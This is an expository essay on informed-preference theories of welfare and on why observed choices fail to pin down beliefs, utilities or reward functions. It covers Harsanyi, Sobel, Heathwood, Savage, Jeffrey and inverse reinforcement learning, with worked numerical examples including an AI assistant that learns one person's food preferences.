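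Harsanyi's "factual-assumptions model" explains how information affects the preferences we form by deliberation. We compare two options by the attributes we assume each has, such as the music and the company at two concerts. How much an attribute matters to us depends on our temperament, experience and social surroundings, but the degree to which an option has it is a question of fact. The resulting preference is informed only if our assumptions are true and cover all the important facts.

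Harsanyi gives no formula, but a simple one would be

V(*x*) = Σ *wₖ* · *bₖ*(*x*)

where *wₖ* is how much the person cares about attribute *k*, and *bₖ*(*x*) is how much of it he believes option *x* has. He imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. Suppose Peter scores the two careers out of 10 on what he cares about, and has been too hopeful about jobs for historians.

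| Attribute | Weight | Mathematics | History, as Peter believes | History, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest of the subject | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Use of his abilities | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Job prospects | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | | 47 | 53 | 45 |

Someone who knows the job market can tell Peter that he is choosing wrongly by his own standards. But Harsanyi doesn't think anyone can properly call his choice wrong on the grounds that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no desire to choose on that basis. That would amount to replacing Peter's weights with someone else's.

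The requirement to cover all the important facts is harder to meet. Suppose Peter has never considered that historians spend months alone in archives. If he already cares about company, we can work out how this fact should affect his choice. If he has no attitude to solitude, the formula has no weight for it, and the only way to get that weight is to tell him about the archives, or send him to an archive, and see how he reacts.

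Harsanyi considers drug addiction a good test of his theory. An addict knows that the drug reduces his control over his life and may ruin his health, work and family, but he also enjoys the euphoria and dreads withdrawal. For Harsanyi, the addict's informed preference is whatever he concludes after careful reflection on these facts, even if he then can't resist the drug. If he concludes that he would be better off continuing, we have to accept that too. The case for continuing is much stronger for a dying patient who depends on painkillers, yet Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. A patient who took them could have known everything Freud knew. Harsanyi holds that informed preferences can differ only because personal attitudes differ, since correct information is the same for everyone.

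### Brandt, Arneson and Railton

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test of whether a desire is rational. The person undergoes "cognitive psychotherapy", repeatedly and vividly picturing the consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. The desire is rational if it survives. Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving would count as rational if the therapy failed to remove it, even if the addict had concluded that he would be much better off without it. Such an addict would have every reason to try medication or hypnosis next. Harsanyi doesn't see why he should let an arbitrary procedure overrule his own judgement.

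In 1989 Richard Arneson described "ideally considered" preferences, which a person would have after thorough deliberation with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. He noticed that these may be of little use to someone who will never deliberate this way, so he added "second-best" preferences, which allow for how firmly the person's actual tastes are fixed. If a man's love of cheap thrills won't change, a friend who wants to do him good should probably give him cheap wine for his birthday, even if ideal deliberation would have made him prefer Shelley's poems.

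James Griffin raised the same difficulty with caviar. He might love it if he had trained his palate, but giving it to him now would not benefit him. Peter Railton's solution is to treat the informed self as an adviser. On this view, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed about his situation and reasoned without error. The informed Griffin could enjoy caviar and still recommend something else for the actual Griffin. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) discusses Railton's solution at length.

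Harsanyi thinks a better description of the options can handle the caviar case without an adviser. Eating caviar with a trained palate and eating it with an untrained palate are different options. Under Griffin's informed preferences, the first ranks highly and the second has no particular value. The state of his palate is part of the option's description, so nobody has to imagine him with different tastes.

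An adviser also needs some standard for giving advice. Shemmer compares the adviser to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. The man wants this for the sake of his own goals, and it needn't be good for the neighbour. An informed self might be just as self-interested, or might despise the actual self for his ignorance and wish him ill. Arneson suggested in 1999 that the adviser's only aim should be the actual self's well-being. Heathwood (2014) points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that this seems circular, because it defines what is good for a person as what an adviser who wanted what is good for him would want him to get. Shemmer instead tries requiring that the adviser could, at least in principle, justify the advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust.

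### Deriving a preference and causing one

These theories use "informed" for two different procedures. We inform an instrumental preference by replacing the false belief behind it and recomputing the preference. Bernard Williams described a man who wants to drink what is in a bottle because he thinks it is gin, when it is really petrol. We can tell that he shouldn't drink it without watching him learn the truth, because we know that he wants a gin and tonic and that the bottle won't provide one.

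We can't recompute a terminal preference from a more basic one, so to inform it we have to expose the person to the facts, or imagine doing so, and see what he then wants. The new preference is a psychological effect of the information and doesn't follow from what he wanted before. Correcting an instrumental preference changes only the probabilities in the expected-utility formula, whereas informing a terminal preference changes the utilities, and the formula doesn't determine how.

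It isn't obvious why such an effect should matter. *Desires based on false beliefs*, a 2010 blog post, describes someone with a brain implant that would make him crave grass if he learned certain facts about plant biology. He would want to eat grass if he were better informed, but this gives him no reason to eat it now or to think that his ordinary diet rests on a mistake.

Some apparent changes in a person's ends are corrections to beliefs about means. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Suppose he wants to enjoy his fruit, values a fruit he loves at 10 and one he dislikes at 0, and thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that he would love pineapple. Pineapple then has an expected value of 1, so he prefers an apple worth 4. If he learns that he would certainly love pineapple, its expected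 value rises to 10 and he prefers it to the apple, though his ends are the same. If instead he had only ever eaten for nourishment, and tasting pineapple made him care about flavour for the first time, his ends would have changed, and we could not have predicted the change from his old ones.

In welfare economics, Douglas Bernheim similarly separates direct judgements, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about alternatives that lead to those outcomes. He defers to people's direct judgements, and to their indirect ones if they are correctly informed. He and Antonio Rangel use the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car doesn't show that a visitor wanted to be hit. Fumagalli (2025) writes in *A Defence of Informed Preference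 Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that Bernheim treats a choice as a mistake only if, among other things, it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser. An analyst following Bernheim would correct Ron's preference for B but not ask what he would want from life after years of study.

Harsanyi's definition allows both procedures. Brandt's therapy relies on how information affects a person, even where a calculation would be enough. The best-known objections to informed-preference theories are mostly about people's ends.

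### Surveying every possible life

Under a full-information theory, an idealised version of a person must be acquainted with every life open to him to determine which would be best for him. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. Descriptions of the lives would not be enough, because some experiences are hard to understand without having them. Living all the lives in turn would also fail, because each one changes the person who goes on to the next. In Sobel's example, someone who had already sampled many possible first kisses could no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anybody.

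He also considers making the person forget each life before starting the next, then restoring all the memories at the end. The person would then remember judging each life by the standards he had while living it. These judgements would conflict, and it isn't clear what standpoint he could use to decide between them.

Don Loeb raised related objections in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). Learning enough would take many lifetimes, and a person's verdict might keep changing as they learned more. A theorist could limit the information to the science of the person's day, but then what is good for someone would implausibly vary with the state of science.

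Ron's doctor needs to know only two cure rates, not how it feels to live as anybody else. The objection still applies to some instrumental preferences, though. Someone who takes up teaching as a means to enjoyable work needs to know what teaching is like, and may have to try it to find out.

One reply is that ordinary judgement is imperfect too. People choose between careers without having lived through both, and some pairs of lives may have no correct ranking. This reply is reasonable for anyone who uses informed preferences as a guide. It is less helpful to a philosopher who holds that a person's good consists in what he would want with full information. If the fully informed version of a person is impossible, or would give no stable answer, then on that theory there is often no fact about what is good for the actual person.

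### Whether the informed self is still the same person

In a 1995 article that Norlin (1995) reviewed, Connie Rosati objects that the informed self may be too unlike the actual one to have any authority. For example, a tactless woman's ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants for her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate lover would.

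Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of deliberate obtuseness, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, means developing some sensibilities and suppressing others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have to change so completely from one to the other that they would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

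Norlin replies that Rosati describes the difficulties of imagining this adviser but doesn't prove that there couldn't be one. He considers it an empirical question whether real people would care about the adviser's wishes. Beaulieu (1997) responds to Rosati's related complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to become. Beaulieu argues that a woman who wishes she were kinder already has that ideal among her motives, and her informed self can take it into account. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allows that the informed standpoint could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made us seek it.

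Shemmer's example of a religious conversion is harder to answer. Suppose a man's informed self converts, and the information permits this without requiring it. The informed self now wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to convert, even after hearing what his informed self wants. If the facts don't settle whether he should convert, the reaction of one possible version of him seems no better a guide than his present view.

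### How the facts are presented

Brandt's therapy requires a person to picture the facts with ideal vividness. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can affect someone differently depending on how they are represented. A smoker might read a table of death rates, look at photographs of diseased lungs or listen to a smoker's widow. All three can be accurate, but they may affect his desire to smoke differently. More vividness isn't always better, since a detailed film of an operation could frighten a patient out of surgery that would save his life.

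A calculation from fixed ends doesn't depend on how the facts are described. If survival is worth 100 and death 0, an operation has an expected utility of 90 whether it is described as one that 90% of patients survive or one in which 10% die. A patient who hears the second description may feel worse about the operation, but that difference doesn't enter the calculation, whereas in Brandt's test the feelings that remain at the end are the result.

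Sobel's later article, a reply to David Enoch, offers a way to choose between presentations. Enoch had asked why anyone who bases a person's good on desires should prefer idealised desires to actual ones. He points out that checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, improving the watch would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for him, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first, unless we secretly think they track something else.

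Sobel answers that there is something to get right, namely what the option is like. Someone who wants to find his favourite ice cream might cleanse his palate between flavours and change the order in which he tastes them, without any prior view about which flavour ought to win. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense a desire for what the person imagines, not for the option itself. A good presentation therefore gives an accurate impression of the option. This would exclude a film that made an operation look more painful than it is, though several accurate presentations might still give a person conflicting desires.

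The grass implant is still a problem. The man who learned plant biology would know more about grass and would want to eat it. Sobel would presumably say that the facts only set off the implant, so the craving doesn't respond to what grass is like. But then a theory of informed ends has to explain how a desire that responds to information differs from one that information merely triggers.

### Asking for less information

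Most of these objections depend on the requirement that the person be fully informed. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments do not apply to a theory that appeals only to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself refers to what people care about in "ordinary optimal conditions", when they are calm and aware of the available information.

Fumagalli defends a theory of this more modest kind. He separates "ideal" preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from "informed" preferences, which people can form with accurate information and considered judgement. He cites Harsanyi, whose definition refers to all the relevant information, as an example of the ideal version. He accepts that the criticisms cast doubt on theories that use ideal or actual preferences, and he defends only those that use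 informed preferences.

Fumagalli answers an objection from Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, who accuse behavioural economists of imagining that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, which mistakes prevent the person from acting on. There is no psychological evidence for such an agent. Fumagalli replies that we can check whether a preference rests on accurate information and is consistent with the person's other preferences without assuming anything about an inner agent. He points to a method of Bernheim and Rangel's that starts from choices. On this method, one option is unambiguously better for someone than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. If a diner chooses soup over salad at every meal, we can conclude that soup is better for him. If he chooses whichever comes first on the menu, it is indeterminate which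 is better, unless some of the choices are demonstrably mistakes.

How much information is enough remains an open question. Fumagalli says it may vary with the person and the choice. Critics object that nobody can set the standard without making value judgements. This objection is fair for the choice of a career or a religion, but less worrying for a choice of medicine, where the patient's own aim determines which facts matter.

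### Counting only actual terminal desires

If the problem with Ron's preference for B is a false belief about a means, we could ignore preferences about means altogether. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends a theory of welfare on which a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he actually wants for its own sake. Each satisfied desire of this kind adds to his welfare in proportion to its intensity, and each frustrated one subtracts from it. Ron's preference for B doesn't count because he wants B only as a means to recovering. A is the better medicine for him because it is more likely to satisfy his existing desire to recover, and we don't have to ask what he would prefer if he were better informed.

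False beliefs can also lead people to satisfy a terminal desire in a way that frustrates weightier ones. In Heathwood's example, a thirsty man doesn't know that the river he is about to drink from is polluted. Suppose quenching his thirst counts as +10 for him, going thirsty as −10, and the desires the illness would frustrate as −60. If he drinks, his total is 10 − 60 = −50, and if he doesn't, it is −10. Drinking is therefore bad for him all things considered, even though it is good for him in itself. Heathwood asks us to compare the two possible lives only up to just before the illness begins, and the life in which he drinks does seem to have gone better up to then.

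This approach also works when information wouldn't remove the desire. Heathwood's later survey describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing he has become severely allergic to cherries. An informed-desire theorist has to suppose that the man would stop wanting the pie if he knew. He might not, since people often go on craving food that makes them ill. Heathwood only has to add up the desires that eating the pie would satisfy and frustrate.

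Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when he gets what he wanted. If late-night advertising makes a man want a gadget and he loses interest when he opens the parcel, then on this view buying it did him no good. But if he remains pleased with it and could afford it, he is better off, even though the advertisement created the desire.

Heathwood himself points out a problem with restricting the theory to terminal desires. A father wants to see top marks on his son's report card, and then sees them. That seems good for the father, yet he may want the marks only for the sake of something else. We could reply that he wants his son to do well and that the marks show it, just as Tom wanted Judy's "Yes" as a sign of her feelings. The father would then benefit from his son's success.

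Heathwood thinks the simple theory he defends is probably false for a different reason. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life better, which is hard to believe. Parfit's desire doesn't depend on a false belief, and giving him more information about the stranger's illness wouldn't solve the problem.

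### Ends that seem to rest on a mistake

Ignoring instrumental desires won't remove every error if some terminal desires also rest on false beliefs. Parfit gives the example of a man who wants to hurt someone for revenge because he falsely believes that this person has injured him. He may want the person to suffer for its own sake.

The blog post *Desires based on false beliefs* distinguishes three ways a false belief can be related to a desire. Suppose a man wants Joe to suffer because he wrongly believes that Joe injured him. The belief may be part of what he wants. In that case he wants the person who injured him to suffer, and hurting Joe doesn't give him that. The belief may instead be a presupposition. He wants Joe to suffer on the assumption that Joe injured him, and since Joe didn't, the desire is cancelled, so that nothing can satisfy or frustrate it. Or the belief may be only a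 cause. He came to hate Joe because of the supposed injury, and now wants him to suffer whether or not Joe is guilty.

| Role of the belief | What he wants | If innocent Joe suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of what he wants | That the person who injured him suffers | He doesn't get what he wants |
| Presupposition | That Joe suffers, given that Joe injured him | The desire is cancelled |
| Cause only | That Joe suffers, guilty or not | He gets what he wants |

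We can find out which it is by asking him whether he would still want Joe to suffer if someone else had done it. Most vengeful people would say no, which makes their desire a conditional preference, and a good record would store it together with its condition. Heathwood and others who count actual desires don't have to say that hurting Joe would benefit such a person.

The man who would say yes is the difficult case. According to the blog post, a theorist who bases reasons on desires must accept that the man has a reason to hurt Joe, however alien we find him. The post treats his false belief as irrelevant history, even if he would lose the desire on learning that Joe was innocent, because this would be a mere causal effect, like that of the implant. Sobel's account suggests that the false belief is relevant, because Joe's innocence is a fact about Joe, and a desire that someone would lose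 on learning the truth about its object is in his sense not really for that object.

Sobel seems right about some milder cases. Someone who dislikes a stranger for having the same accent as a bad teacher, and would stop if he got to know the stranger, has little reason to respect his own dislike. But information can remove a desire even when nothing was wrong with it. A person might lose all pleasure in eating after studying digestion, and we wouldn't conclude that he had never really wanted to eat. So predicting that information would remove a terminal preference isn't enough to call it mistaken. A false belief about what the thing is like seems to be a good reason to call the preference mistaken, and in most such cases we could restate it as a conditional preference and correct it by recomputing.

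### Criticising beliefs and criticising preferences

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false supposition or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault is strictly speaking in the judgement and not in the passion. On this view, anyone who criticises Ron's preference for B is really criticising his belief about B, and nobody can criticise his desire to recover.

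Harsanyi agrees with Hume that reason only discovers facts and invents concepts to make sense of them, and that our drives determine what we prefer once the facts are settled. But he thinks our desires depend on factual assumptions, so reason can suggest ends as well as means. For example, if someone who loves the wit in Haydn's music learns that a composer she has never heard wrote with the same wit, she has found something new to want for its own sake.

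Hume's claim fits Ron well, but not everyone with the wrong instrumental preference. The man who still turns into the hardware shop after learning about the adhesive strip has no false belief left to correct, so the criticism has to be about how he formed his preference.

John Broome argues in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) that Hume's followers have trouble limiting criticism of preferences even to inconsistency. He describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes,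 so his preferences aren't circular.

If Maurice may draw any distinction he likes, anyone can explain away any inconsistency, and the demand for consistency rules nothing out. For that demand to rule anything out, we have to say that some differences between outcomes are too trivial to justify a preference. A strict follower of Hume would reject this, because it already places a rational limit on what people may want for its own sake. Fumagalli's theory has the same problem, since he requires informed preferences to be reasonably consistent.

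### Paternalism

Harsanyi denies that calling a preference mistaken gives us permission to override it. In his view, a democratic society may use force to stop people from harming themselves only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt innocent bystanders. But he thinks we may refuse to help people harm themselves. For example, we have no duty to buy an alcoholic another drink, although we have no right to forcibly stop him from drinking.

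Informed-preference theories also have to specify whose information should count. Nobody has direct access to the facts, so Harsanyi says that each of us has to define another person's informed preferences by the best information we have, which may contain errors. Two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will disagree about what an informed Ron would want. Ron, using the best information he has, will think that his informed preference is for B, so until he accepts the evidence, only other people will claim that he would want A if he knew the facts.

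Harsanyi suggests two ways to find out someone's informed preferences. We can analyse the person's actual preferences, as when we assume that a patient would want the most effective medicine if he knew which one it was. Or we can look at what knowledgeable people value and assume that this person would value it too, unless something prevents him from benefiting from it. The second method is more open to abuse, because an observer can easily mistake his own circle's tastes for the effects of knowledge. Heathwood reports a similar suspicion about philosophers who are confident that full information would stop people from wanting to torture kittens or count blades of grass. They may be assuming, without noticing, that becoming fully informed removes desires for things that aren't good to get.

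A doctor who thinks Ron is wrong about B can show him the trials, and Ron can question them or ask for a second opinion. An official who tells the grass counter that he would prefer botany if fully informed has no comparable evidence.

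## What choices reveal about beliefs and ends

A doctor can correct Ron's choice of medicine because Ron has told the doctor what he wants and why. An observer who has only seen Ron choose has to infer both. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her choices. If she picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may prefer the taste of ice cream but think vegetables are healthier. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

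Suppose good health is worth 10 to Alice and poor health 0, and that we add this to the pleasure of the meal.

| Explanation | Pleasure (vegetables, ice cream) | Chance of good health, as she believes | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the taste of vegetables | 6, 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 11, 9 |
| She wants to be healthy | 2, 6 | 0.9, 0.3 | 11, 9 |

Vegetables lead by 2 either way. Watching her for longer doesn't help if the menu stays the same. People sometimes pick the option they like less, and many models make the chance of this depend only on the size of the lead. In the commonest model, a lead of 2 means that Alice picks vegetables 88% of the time, whichever explanation is true. All the assistant learns is that

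(*t*ᵥ − *t*ᵢ) + *h* · (*p*ᵥ − *p*ᵢ) = 2

where *t* is the pleasure of each meal, *h* is how much more good health is worth than poor health, and *p* is the chance of good health she expects from each meal. This is one equation with five unknowns.

The assistant can learn more by offering Alice a new ice cream that tastes like the old one but is as healthy as vegetables. If she wants to be healthy, the new ice cream scores 6 + 9 = 15 and she switches to it. If she likes the taste of vegetables and thinks food makes no difference to her health, it scores 4 + 5 = 9 and she keeps eating vegetables. But an Alice who wants to be healthy will switch only if she thinks the new ice cream has more than a 0.5 chance of keeping her well. If she thinks the chance is lower, she will keep eating vegetables, and the assistant may wrongly conclude that she likes them.

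### Betting on an operation

Economists usually infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a well-known case in which this method fails. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances and asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation has a 0.5 chance of success. If she died, he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, so *x* dollars would be worth only *x*/2 to him. A bet that pays $50 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 to him, and one that pays $100 if she dies is also worth 0.5 × 100/2 = 25, so he is indifferent between them. A theorist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him in both cases will conclude that he considers success twice as likely as failure, giving it a probability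 of 2/3. Mrs Smith might agree to the operation because of this figure, even though it partly reflects how much her husband would miss her.

Economists call this state-dependent utility. Ann's bet on the oil price raised the same problem, since she might have needed the money more if oil was expensive. The theorist can't detect the problem from Mr Smith's bets, because they satisfy all of Savage's axioms. They would satisfy the axioms even if his wife's death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing to him. He would then see no point in betting on failure, and the theorist would conclude that he was certain of success.

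Some other reactions can be detected from choices. Suppose his wife's death would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that *x* dollars would be worth √*x* to him instead of *x*. Compare a bet on her death, which he gives a 0.5 chance, with a bet on an outcome in which she lives, which he gives a 0.1 chance. With a prize of $100, he prefers the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, he prefers the first, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The event he seems to think more likely changes with the prize, so the theorist can tell that something is wrong.

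Baccelli repeats an algebraic observation, which the economist Edi Karni often makes, about how many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences. For each state *s*, choose any positive number *a*(*s*), and let

P′(*s*) = P(*s*) · *a*(*s*) / *K*  and  U′(*s*, *x*) = U(*s*, *x*) / *a*(*s*)

where *K* is the sum of P(*s*) · *a*(*s*) over all the states, which keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. When we multiply probability by utility, *a*(*s*) cancels, so the expected utility of every act is simply divided by *K* and the ranking stays the same. The theorist's mistake amounts to setting *a* at 1 for success and 1/2 for failure. *K* is then 3/4, and the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

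*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that we can't test whether the probabilities in Savage's theory are a person's real beliefs, even if the person has such beliefs and chooses as the theory requires. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. For example, Mr Smith might say that if he knew the chance of success was 0.5, he would be indifferent between $50 on success and $100 on failure. That would show how much less money would mean to him as a widower. Since he is also indifferent between those bets now, he must think the chance is 0.5.

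### Mixing probability and value

Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities and desirabilities to the same propositions, so there are more ways to change both without changing the preferences they represent. *Probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a traveller at a fork who could be in either of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She doesn't yet know which path she will take, and gives each combination of world and path a probability of 1/4.

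The post transforms her probabilities and desirabilities by treating them as coordinates and rotating them. A simpler change of the same kind shows why this is possible. If V(*X*) is the desirability of *X*, choose a number *c* and let

P′(*X*) = P(*X*) · (1 − *c*V(*X*))  and  V′(*X*) = V(*X*) / (1 − *c*V(*X*))

As long as *c*V(*X*) is below 1, V′ increases with V, so the ranking of propositions stays the same. The new probabilities still add up to 1 if the desirabilities average 0, as they do here. The table uses *c* = 1/2.

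| World and path | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left (city) | 4/16 | 1 | 2/16 | 2 |
| Left World, right (bandits) | 4/16 | −1 | 6/16 | −0.67 |
| Right World, right (village) | 4/16 | 0.5 | 3/16 | 0.67 |
| Right World, left (swamp) | 4/16 | −0.5 | 5/16 | −0.4 |

The desirability of going left rises from 0.25 to about 0.29, and that of going right rises from −0.25 to about −0.22, so she still goes left. But she now seems to hold the bizarre belief that if she goes left, there is a 5/7 chance that she is in the world where she should have gone right. A commenter asked how a choice could be correlated with hidden facts in this way. The post's author agreed that it was weird, but replied that it follows from Jeffrey's axioms and that ruling it out with axioms like Savage's would be cheating.

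Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that preferences in Jeffrey's theory don't determine a single probability function. Given the infinite set of propositions the theory assumes, this means that preferences don't even determine which of two propositions a person thinks more likely. The traveller's four combinations were equally likely before the change and have four different probabilities after it.

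There are several ways to make the probabilities unique. *subjective naturalism in decision theory savage vs jeffrey* mentions two. One is to assume unbounded utility, because if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, any *c* other than 0 makes some probability negative. The other is to treat people's judgements about which of two things is more likely as data in their own right. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) instead adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it rains, we will stay at home", and proves that a rational ranking of these fixes the probabilities.

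Even if only one pair of probability and utility functions fits a person's preferences, that pair may not describe what the person believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and utilities but keeps his old preferences. Because his preferences are the same, the usual theorems would assign him his old probabilities and utilities, which he no longer has. This objection matters less to someone who only wants to predict Holmes's choices than to someone who wants to correct his beliefs.

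### Replacing a belief

The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* asks why human preferences divide into beliefs and values. We tend to think that beliefs can be wrong and that values deserve more respect. The post's example is Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones. If the same preferences can be split in many ways, it isn't obvious which part to replace. One commenter called the choice of split "not that interesting", since behaviour stays the same, but the author answered that it matters for a proposal like Yudkowsky's.

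Mr Smith's case suggests that the author is right. Suppose he sees a scan result that is 1.5 times as likely if the operation will fail as if it will succeed. His probability of failure rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but he still prefers to bet on success, because each dollar of the prize is worth 0.4 to him if he bets on success and 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 if he bets on failure. The theorist, who thought his probability of failure was 1/3, raises it to 3/7. She also predicts that he will bet on success, by the same ratio, 4/7 to 3/7. Her mistake about his beliefs therefore doesn't affect her prediction when she updates on the evidence. But if she learns that the true chance of failure is 0.6 and substitutes that for his supposed belief, she will predict that he bets on failure, by 0.6 to 0.4. This prediction is wrong because she has corrected the belief but kept a utility function that was accurate only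 in combination with the old one.

The post's author suggests that evolution may have favoured people who start from similar probabilities and differ mainly in their utilities, because they can then share conclusions without repeating all the evidence. Other commenters doubt that behaviour can always be divided into beliefs and utilities. A dog poked with a hot poker whenever it barks may learn that barking causes pain, or the experience may only weaken the brain connections that lead to barking. In the second case, there may be no separate belief to correct.

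### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Here the difficulty remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person believes. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. As *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it, we give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and replace the reward *r* with

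*r*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *a* is the action, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less.

To see why behaviour stays the same, consider a path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second adds γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), but it comes one step later, so we multiply it by γ and get γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁). The two terms containing Φ(*s*₁) cancel. The same happens at every later state, and after *n* steps the total addition is

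γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the task ends, we can set the potential of the final state to 0. If it goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks the first term towards 0, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total for every path from *s*₀ therefore changes by −Φ(*s*₀). When the next state is uncertain, this holds for each possible path and so for their average.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the same for people who sometimes choose the worse option. The change shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the chance of choosing each action depends only on the differences between those values. If two rewards produce the same choices in such people, given the same beliefs and discount factor, the rewards differ only by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general sets of states and actions,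 and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the reward for events that never occur. People who always choose the best option reveal even less, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to the reward that preserve their behaviour. If Alice never chose ice cream, for instance, we couldn't tell whether the value of the option she chose was higher by 2 or by 200.

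Suppose Alice wants to be healthy. We give the healthy state a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. Her meal is a short task, so we can set γ to 1.

| Event | Alice's reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eating vegetables | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |
| Eating ice cream | 6 | 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9 |
| Being healthy | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Being ill | 0 | 0 |

Both columns predict that vegetables will lead 11 to 9, but the second makes vegetables the end and gives health no value. Here each later state's potential equals its value, so adding the potential moves the value of the end back to the means.

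An even less informative reward function also fits. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we can always fit a person's choices by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. Alice would get −0.13 for vegetables, −2.13 for ice cream and nothing for health. This assumes that she likes doing whatever she usually does, so it doesn't explain her choices.

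### When the wrong reward does harm

The altered reward is good enough for some purposes. If someone offers Alice a treat worth 3 to her for eating ice cream, both columns predict that she will accept, by 12 to 11. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data. They also describe how Google researchers estimated drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A route planner may not need to know whether drivers like a road for its scenery or its speed, as long as the road doesn't change.

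If the manufacturer changes its recipe so that ice cream becomes as healthy as vegetables, Alice's own reward for ice cream rises to 6 + 9 = 15, against 11 for vegetables. An assistant that has stored the altered reward still has 11 for vegetables and 9 for ice cream, because those figures include the health effects of the old recipe. It will go on serving vegetables, which give her 4 less reward than ice cream would. A similar problem arises when her beliefs change. If Alice learns that vegetables are no better for her than the old ice cream, her totals become 2 + 3 = 5 for vegetables and 6 + 3 = 9 for ice cream, so she switches to ice cream, but the assistant's figures stay the same.

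The cancellation also depends on the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that reward changes that are harmless under one discount factor can alter the best behaviour under another. If we build the altered reward with γ = 0.9 and a planner uses 0.5, the first step adds 0.9Φ(*s*₁) and the second subtracts only 0.5Φ(*s*₁). The remaining 0.4Φ(*s*₁) rewards the planner for reaching states with high potential, whether or not the person wants to be in them.

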